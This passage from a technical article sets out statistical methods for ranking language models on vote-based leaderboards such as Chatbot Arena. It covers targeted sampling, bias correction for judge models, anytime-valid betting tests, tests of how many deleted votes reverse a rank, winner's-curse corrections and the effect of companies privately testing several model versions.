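Spreading votes evenly is wasteful if the publisher only wants to separate A from B. How much targeting saves depends on what the scores are supposed to describe. Starting from the existing 20,000 votes, the following numbers of new votes would give an even chance of resolving A and B at the simultaneous threshold:

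| Where the new votes go | New votes needed |
|---|---|
| All ten pairs equally | 124,000 |
| The seven pairs that include A or B, if the target gives all pairs equal weight | 78,000 |
| A against B only, if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right | 31,000 |

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, direct votes between A and B are the most informative. But if the model is only an approximation and the publisher uses inverse-probability weighting to give all pairs equal weight, part of the estimated gap between A and B comes from how each does against C, D and E. Even unlimited votes on A against B would then reduce the gap's standard error only from 4.9 points to 3.8, which is not enough to resolve a 5-point gap. The best plan under this weighting brings the A–B pair to 23,000 votes and each of the six other pairs that include A or B to 11,500.

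A publisher could also drop the scores and ask only whether A wins most of its contests with B. Answering this from direct votes alone would take about 34,000 new votes, only 3,000 more than relying on the Bradley-Terry model. For a claim about one pair, the extra votes are worthwhile because the answer doesn't depend on that model or on which other competitors are on the leaderboard.

Sargent and colleagues tested a targeted rule in their simulation of ten language models. The goal was to certify the best model by showing that it is first and the other nine are not. After each vote, the rule recomputes the rank sets. Nine times out of ten, it picks a pair that includes at least one model that has not yet been shown to be first or ruled out. Otherwise, it picks any pair at random.

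| Method, with 10,000 votes | Share of 200 trials in which it certified the best model |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 38% |
| Targeted sampling | 52% |
| Targeted sampling plus predictions from judge models | 74% |

Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. After every vote, the rule uses the results only to choose the next pair. The claim is made once, after the planned 10,000 votes.

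Targeting votes doesn't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than more adaptive rules, though they were estimating a single model's performance rather than a ranking. A rule that directs votes to the most uncertain comparisons can use many of them on two nearly equal models whose order no feasible number of votes would settle.

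### Adding predictions from a judge model

The last row of the table comes from PP-Rank, Sargent and colleagues' own estimator. It adds data from an AI judge that predicts which answer people would prefer. The judge is cheap enough to run on many thousands of prompts that no person has rated, but its predictions differ from people's preferences, so PP-Rank uses the human votes to measure and remove the difference.

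The idea is easiest to see with one pair. Suppose that, on the prompts without human votes, the judge predicts that A beats B 58% of the time. On the prompts with human votes it predicts 57%, but people preferred A only 51% of the time. The judge therefore overrates A by 6 percentage points, and subtracting this from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 52%. In general,

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the unrated prompts) + average over the rated prompts of (human result − λ × judge's prediction).

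The number λ sets how much the judge counts. At 0, only the human votes count, and at 1, the judge counts in full. The judge's average is added once and subtracted once, so its bias cancels on average for any λ.

PP-Rank does the same with the equations that determine the Bradley-Terry scores. If p is the fitted probability that the first model wins, h the human result and f the judge's prediction, each human vote contributes

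(1/P) × [(h − p) − λ(f − p)],

where P is again the probability with which the platform chose the pair. Each unrated prompt contributes λ(f − p) for every pair. The fitted scores are those at which the average human contribution and the average judge contribution add up to zero for every model. With λ = 0, this is the weighted human-only fit.

Sargent and colleagues estimate λ from the data to minimise the variance of the scores. A useless judge gets a λ near 0, so in large samples the total variance is no higher than without the judge. λ can differ between pairs, which helps when a judge compares some models well and others badly, though the main simulation used one value for all pairs.

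In that simulation, with votes concentrated on the current top five, the judge reduced the average squared error of the scores by about 36%. The same improvement without a judge would take about 1.55 times as many votes. The rank sets shrank less, from an average of 2.07 positions to 1.87. The estimator's average success rate in certifying ten moderately difficult statements about the top or bottom of the list rose from 53% to 69%.

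The judge's preferences must be corrected. When Sargent and colleagues used them alone, the interval for at least one of the 45 score differences almost never contained the true value, under every sampling rule they tried. A correction without inverse-probability weights did nearly as badly when the sampling rule favoured the top models.

The gains would probably be smaller with real voters. The reward model that stands in for them always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, whereas people often disagree. If the judge's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the human results and unrated prompts are unlimited, the correction reduces the variance of a win rate by a fraction ρ². Suppose people split 70–30 on every prompt, favouring A on half the prompts and B on the other half. Even a judge that knew every split exactly would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the individual votes,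 so the correction would reduce the variance by 16%.

This is also why a judge can't replace human votes entirely. As long as people's preferences are noisy, Sargent and colleagues' result still holds with a judge, so every pair needs a lasting chance of selection. A good judge can make that chance smaller, which saves money if some models are expensive to run. In a separate simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by 53% at about the same precision when the judge predicted the true preference probabilities exactly. The saving fell to 14% for a judge halfway between perfect and useless, and to almost nothing for a useless one.

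Chatzi and colleagues had applied the same correction to rankings in 2024, using win rates instead of Bradley-Terry scores and assuming that the platform picks pairs uniformly at random. They took Chatbot Arena votes on 12 models and asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 to judge the same answers. Each trial used 6,336 comparisons but included the human votes for only 990 of them. As a benchmark, they computed rank sets from the human votes on all 6,336.

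Rank sets from GPT-4's verdicts alone were narrow but often wrong by that benchmark. The position they most often included differed from the benchmark's for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After correction with the 990 human votes, it differed for 3 models. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 votes gave a better balance of width and agreement than the votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's did not. This is better evidence about real voters than Sargent and colleagues' simulation, though the models and judges are old and the true ranks remain unknown.

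### Borrowing votes from other tasks

To rank models on a task with few votes of its own, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, also use the votes on other tasks. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and assume that a few shared abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain most of it:

score of model m on task t = sum over abilities of (importance for task t × strength of model m).

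The saving comes from estimating fewer numbers. Fitting ten tasks separately for thirty models requires 290 free scores, while assuming two shared abilities requires only 74 free quantities. A model's results in mathematics then also help estimate its rank in coding, to the extent that both tasks draw on the same abilities.

Li and colleagues first estimate the whole table roughly from a third of the votes. They use another third to refine each model's strengths, and the last third to refine the importance of each ability for each task. They then use a bootstrap to compute joint intervals for the score gaps, and derive rank sets and top-K certificates from those intervals.

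In a study of thirty leading models and ten task categories on Arena, this method recovered the top models substantially better than separate fits did when a task had few votes. It also gave much more informative rank sets and top-K certificates.

The extra precision depends on the assumption about shared abilities. If a model has an unusual strength that matters for only one task, the method tends to pull its score on that task towards what its other results predict, and the interval doesn't account for that error. The theory also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds within each task and that no task or pair gets far fewer votes than the others. Borrowed votes are therefore most useful for a first ranking on a new or small task. It would be sensible to check a surprising result with votes on that task alone before announcing it.

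### Checking the results more than once

All the intervals so far assume that someone decides in advance how many votes to collect and computes the intervals once. But leaderboards usually update as votes arrive, and a company may wait to announce first place until the intervals support it.

Each look at the results is another chance to mistake a temporary lead for a real difference. If A and B are equally good, the chance of finding a false difference is 5% with a single test, 14% with five evenly spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. It approaches 100% if voting and testing continue indefinitely.

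Repeated checking also makes rank sets less reliable. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 test questions and checked the standings 200 times. Ordinary rank sets with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the same sets were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs.

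A reader who checks the leaderboard on a date unrelated to the results still gets the stated coverage for that day. The guarantee no longer holds if people use the results to choose when to stop collecting votes or announce a ranking, or if every update in a series has to be right.

### How betting gives a lasting guarantee

Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of ever making a false claim below 5%, however often someone checks the results. The usual tool is an imaginary bettor who starts with one unit of money. To test whether A is better than B, the bettor stakes a fixed fraction of their current money on A in every vote between the two. If the fraction is 1%, a win for A multiplies the money by 1.01 and a loss multiplies it by 0.99.

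If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the bettor's money can't grow on average. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20 units, we can declare A better with an error rate of at most 5%, however often we checked. Statisticians call the bettor's running total an e-process.

A ranking needs a bettor for each direction of each pair, which makes 20 bettors for five models. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method, SERPANT, for pairwise votes that arrive over time and pairs the platform chooses adaptively. Khosravi and Huo describe its correction as Bonferroni, so with 20 directions, each bettor has to reach 400 units instead of 20. The method then adds the orders that follow from those already established.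 For example, if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

The price is more votes. The following rough calculation counts only direct votes between A and B, with a true gap of 5 points and a Bonferroni correction in every row:

| Method | A–B votes for an even chance of resolving the pair |
|---|---|
| One planned look | 38,000 |
| Betting, with the ideal stake | 50,000 |
| Betting, with the money divided among five stakes | up to 65,000 |

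The ideal stake for a 5-point gap is about 1.4% of the bettor's money, but choosing it requires knowing the gap. Dividing the money among several stakes removes that requirement but is somewhat slower, and the stakes must be small enough. Khosravi and Huo's default stakes start at 3%, which suits the test questions they have in mind. On votes with a 5-point gap, even a bettor staking 3% would lose money in the long run, so the method would almost never separate A from B.

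In return, the evaluation can stop early when the gap is larger than expected. If A led by 15 points, the bettor with five suitable stakes would typically finish after about 7,000 votes, while a publisher who had planned for a 5-point gap would have to collect all 38,000.

A publisher who updates once a month can more simply divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the year's updates. With ten pairs and twelve updates, the Bonferroni critical value rises from 2.81 to 3.53, so an even chance of resolving a given gap requires 58% more votes. This approach works with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, including their indirect evidence and any weights, while betting on direct votes alone does not. Betting is better when updates are continuous or their number is unknown.

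### Anytime-valid ranks on fixed tests

Two papers from September 2026 apply betting to leaderboards that score every model on the same questions. They measure effort in questions and test runs, which don't translate directly into votes, but they show the possible savings and pitfalls.

Khosravi and Huo improve on Bonferroni by testing whole orderings of the models. Five models have 541 orderings if ties are allowed. For each ordering, the method averages the money of all the bettors who would have to be wrong if that ordering were true, and it discards the ordering when the average reaches 20. It then reports only statements that are true in every remaining ordering. In the simulation with 200 looks, this method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

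It also lets the operator stop testing a model as soon as the question about that model is answered. On past results for 395 models, deciding which were in the top three on the knowledge test MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the boundary. Ordinary methods certify more than this approach does when someone checks the results only once, early in the evaluation. With a planned check halfway through, the two approaches were about equal on most of the six tests.

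In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a different source of uncertainty, the variation in a model's answers from run to run, by repeating the same test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method settled 41 of 45 pairs of models after two runs, while the fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six.

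They also adapted SERPANT to this setting and found that it could report false advantages when two models were equal on average but each did better on different questions, and when answers within a dialogue depended on each other. In the first case, a series of questions that favour one model can probably push a bettor past the threshold before the other questions arrive. Gao, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by grouping dependent questions into blocks, betting on each block in proportion to its size, and checking the totals only after a complete run.

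SERPANT was designed for a stream of independent votes, so these failures don't show that it is wrong for that purpose. But votes on a public site can also lack independence in similar ways. A week with unusually many coding requests could enrich the bettor who backs the better coding model, and one visitor who casts 72 votes could enrich the bettor who backs that visitor's favourite. Betting once per visitor instead of once per vote should fix the second problem, but results would take longer.

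## Checking for errors that the intervals do not count

All the intervals so far, including the ones that allow repeated checks, measure sampling noise, which is how much the results would vary if the same site collected new votes in the same way. But a rank can be misleading for other reasons, and each needs its own check. A handful of unusual votes may decide the rank, or a company may have picked the model because of a lucky score. Readers may also apply the rank to tasks that the votes don't represent.

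### How many votes hold up a rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, look for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the order. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and choose two models, such as the first and second.
2. For each vote, estimate how much deleting it would change the gap between them. Deleting a vote moves the scores by about H⁻¹ times that vote's gradient, the same ingredients as in the sandwich standard error.
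3. Sort the votes by this effect and delete the ones that favour the leader most, up to a chosen share of the record.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and see whether the order has changed.

To test the top k, they repeat this for pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest pair. Because the last step is an exact refit, every reversal they report is real. But the approximation can miss reversals, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

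In the five-model leaderboard, deleting one of A's wins over B reduces A's lead by about 0.07 points. Deleting 72 of them, or 0.36% of the 20,000 votes, puts B first. These deletions can reverse a close gap because each one shifts it in the same direction. Deleting 72 votes at random would typically move the gap by only 0.3 points, because most of the effects would cancel.

For evenly spread votes and win rates near one half, the number of deletions needed is roughly

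z × √(N / (K − 1)),

where z is the gap in standard errors, N the total number of votes and K the number of models. A gap that just passes the single-pair test (z = 1.96) would take 139 deletions in the five-model example, or 0.7% of the votes. With two million votes it would take about 1,390, which is only 0.07%. A tiny percentage is therefore normal on a large leaderboard, even for a gap that the votes establish.

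Huang and colleagues ran the test on several public sets of votes. They also applied it to Arena's older ranking rule, which lets several models share first place:

| Leaderboard | Votes | Deletions that swap first and second | Deletions that change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
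| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The first row, the paper's headline result, is less serious than it sounds. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of these votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Random deletion of 1% moves the gap between two models' scores by about a tenth of its standard error, so the top two models must have been only about 0.07 standard errors apart. No test of the difference would have settled their order. The two votes deleted in the first row were losses by one of these models to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th, and such upsets affect the scores more than ordinary losses.

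MT-bench was the only set of chatbot votes in which removing 1% of the votes did not change the leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may explain this. The leader's margin probably matters at least as much, since it is more than three standard errors by the formula above.

Ranks based on intervals change at their own thresholds, which is how Search Arena could need fewer deletions in the last column than in the one before. In the five-model example, the score intervals of A and D are less than a point apart. Deleting about a dozen of A's wins over D makes the intervals overlap, and D would then share first place under the older rule. E's last place is harder to change. It takes about 70 deletions before the simultaneous intervals no longer show that D is better than E, and 260 to reverse their order.

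An interval accounts for how scores would vary across new samples of votes, while a deletion test uses only the votes already collected and doesn't assume that they are independent. When all votes have similar influence, the test adds little, because the number of deletions gives mostly the same information as the gap measured in standard errors. The test is more useful when a few votes have a lot of influence. In the earlier example where only 50 votes linked two groups of models, deleting one of those votes would change every score gap between the groups by about 7 points.

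The list of influential votes is often more useful than their number. If most of them come from one user or one repeated prompt, the analyst can refit without that source. People may also vote dishonestly to raise or lower a model's rank, and neither intervals nor deletion tests reliably detect this.

### Why the leader's score is too high

Luck usually helps a model reach first place. If all five models were equally good, the leader would still score about 4 points above the average and 2.3 points above the runner-up. Its ordinary 95% interval would contain its true score in only about 88% of samples. With 20 equally good models, that share would fall to about 60%.

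The bias shrinks when the leader really is ahead. If the true scores equalled the estimates in the table, the winner's score would be too high by about 1.3 points on average. Around 0.9 points of that would come from samples in which a weaker model finished first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates these quantities because they matter to different people. A buyer who will use the chosen model wants to know how far its score is overstated and how much worse it may be than the best available model. Someone who will keep testing and switching models cares more about the bias in the estimate of the best achievable score.

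*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives a correction that accounts for our choosing to look at A because it came first. With the part of the data that is independent of A's estimated score held fixed, A comes first whenever its estimate is above 1508. Given that A came first, its estimate therefore follows a normal distribution cut off below 1508. The corrected estimate is 1511.5, the true score for which the observed 1512 is the median of this distribution. The 95% interval contains the true scores for which 1512 falls within the middle 95% of the distribution. It runs from 1502 to 1518, compared with 1506 to 1518 before the correction.

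A corrected estimate of this kind is equally likely to be too high or too low, but it isn't unbiased in the usual sense. According to *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009), Stallard, Todd and Whitehead showed that no unbiased estimate exists for a winner when the same sample is used to pick it.

The conditional interval becomes too wide to be useful when the scores are close. If B had scored 1511, the lower limit for A would have dropped to about 1467. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore propose a hybrid, which uses a small part of the permitted error for joint intervals for all the scores and applies the conditional method inside them. If we use 0.5 of the 5 percentage points for the joint intervals, they extend about 10 points on either side of each score, so A's lower limit cannot fall below about 1502. With B at its actual score of 1507, A's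 hybrid interval is about 1503 to 1518.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) correctly objects that splitting the error this way prevents the hybrid from returning to the ordinary interval even when the winner is far ahead. In this example, though, the split widens the interval by only about 0.1 points on each side.

Publishers who quote the leader's score or the size of its lead need to correct for having chosen the leader after seeing the votes. Simultaneous difference intervals already allow for this choice when the claim is only about order. Collecting fresh votes on the winner also works and is easier to explain.

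### Choosing a model before it reaches the list

These corrections cover only the models on the leaderboard, but a company can also test several versions of a model privately and release only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

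In the paper's own test of the strategy, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were submitted and scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Testing the difference directly supports this, because the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the paper's objection, since a company that may keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models slightly exceeds the margin of error of about 34 points, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version.

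The main dispute was over the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a company choosing among versions of varying quality and reported large gains, although it gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Arena also argued that real differences between versions shouldn't count as bias, because helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena simulated identical versions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

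We can check that figure with the formula for a new model's standard error, 347/√m. If a company tests identical versions and keeps the highest score, the expected gain in points is:

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Ties would reduce these gains by about 15%, which brings the last figure close to Arena's. Arena is therefore right that noise alone can't produce 100 points. But 11 points can matter near the top of its list, where they would have lifted the tenth model to fourth place in mid-November 2026.

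In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the reply did not address the paper's point. The company can see the private scores before deciding which model to release, so publishing only that model's score creates the bias.

Arena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether the old votes stay in the fit. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave 60% of the bias, or between 6 and 7 of the 11 points. Scoring the model only on votes cast after its release would remove this bias immediately, but the interval would be wider for a while.

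Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several versions privately. It doesn't specify how many fresh votes a model tested this way needs before it loses its "preliminary" tag. In its earlier reply, Arena planned to require 2,000, and only when more than ten models had been in testing at the same time. Showing the number of versions tested next to the tag on the leaderboard would help readers.

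### Questions, subjects and whole benchmarks as samples

An interval also depends on what the analyst treats as a random draw. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show this with the knowledge test MMLU. Their data cover 15 models and 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The difference in average accuracy between two models is the same in every analysis, but its standard error changes with the unit:

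| Unit treated as a random draw | Number of units | Marginal 95% rank sets |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question in one wording | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
| One prompt wording | 100 | Almost the same |
| One subject | 57 | Sets overlap, and three models could be fourth |

The first analysis is valid only for this exact set of questions and wordings. To generalise to new subjects, one has to use the variation between subjects. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across the 57 subjects, its standard error would be 4/√57, or 0.53 points. Treating all 570,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of no more than about 0.1 points for models that differ on a quarter of their answers.

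Having fewer subjects than wordings does not fully explain why the subject sets are wider. When Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 of the wordings, the models were still clearly separated. The subjects themselves differ a great deal. On clinical knowledge the models form several distinct groups, while on virology almost none can be told apart.

The paper also suggests testing whether a difference exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy. The same idea works for votes. D's simultaneous interval for its lead over E starts at 4.6 points, so the 20,000 votes are enough to show that E is last, but not that it trails D by at least 5 points.

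In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build prediction intervals for a model's rank on a new task, rather than on average. They compute a rank set for each model on each known task. A model's interval then runs from a low quantile of its sets' lower ends to a high quantile of their upper ends. The interval contains the model's rank on the new task with at least a stated probability, if that task comes from the same population as the known ones.

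That probability can be low. For TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini chose settings that guarantee only 45%. A higher guarantee would have widened the ranges. The repeated measurements on each dataset are cross-validation scores, which come from refitting a model on different parts of the data. Neither paper runs the same language model more than once on the same question.

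More data narrows a prediction interval only up to a point. In one simulation with ten models and 20 tasks, raising the number of measurements per task from 10 to 200 cut the average width from 57% of the possible range to 32%. Tripling the number of tasks then reduced it only to 31%. The remaining width mostly reflects real variation in the models' ranks between tasks, which more testing cannot remove.

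### What carries over to votes

If each vote comes with its own request and freshly written answers, differences between requests and between runs of the same model add to the variation in the votes. The ordinary standard error therefore covers these differences, which a fixed test leaves out. It doesn't cover a change in the kinds of request or in the people who vote.

Suppose the 20,000 votes come from ten equally common kinds of request, and A's lead over B varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of A's average lead over these ten kinds is still about 4.9 points. If the ten are only a sample of the kinds that matter, the standard error rises to about 8.0 points, and even unlimited votes on the same ten would only reduce it to 6.3. On a single new kind of request, A would have only about a 59% chance of being better than B. Both standard errors are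 correct, but the first applies to claims about this mix of ten kinds, and the second to claims about the wider set they were sampled from.

The prediction method itself is harder to apply to Arena's votes. Neuhof and Benjamini computed rank sets for 45 models from Arena's public votes. They pooled all requests instead of treating the prompt categories as separate tasks, because one prompt can belong to several categories. Their marginal sets matched Arena's rank spreads for about half the models and were wider for nearly all the others. An operator who wants to treat the categories as separate tasks would first have to sort each prompt into exactly one category.

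### Deciding which checks a claim needs

1. Write the claim as one or more score gaps, and state which requests and voters it covers. If the appropriate difference intervals include zero, stop there. The remaining checks can weaken a claim but can't rescue it.
2. Run the deletion test on the gaps that remain. If far fewer deletions reverse the order than the formula predicts, or if the deleted votes share a source, refit without that source.
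3. If the claim quotes the score or lead of whichever model came first, use the hybrid correction or collect fresh votes.
4. For a new model, ask how many versions the company tested on the same site. If there were several, or if the company won't say, use only votes cast after it chose which version to release.
5. If the claim extends to other tasks, fit the scores separately for each kind of request and report how much the order changes. With only two or three kinds, limit the claim to those.
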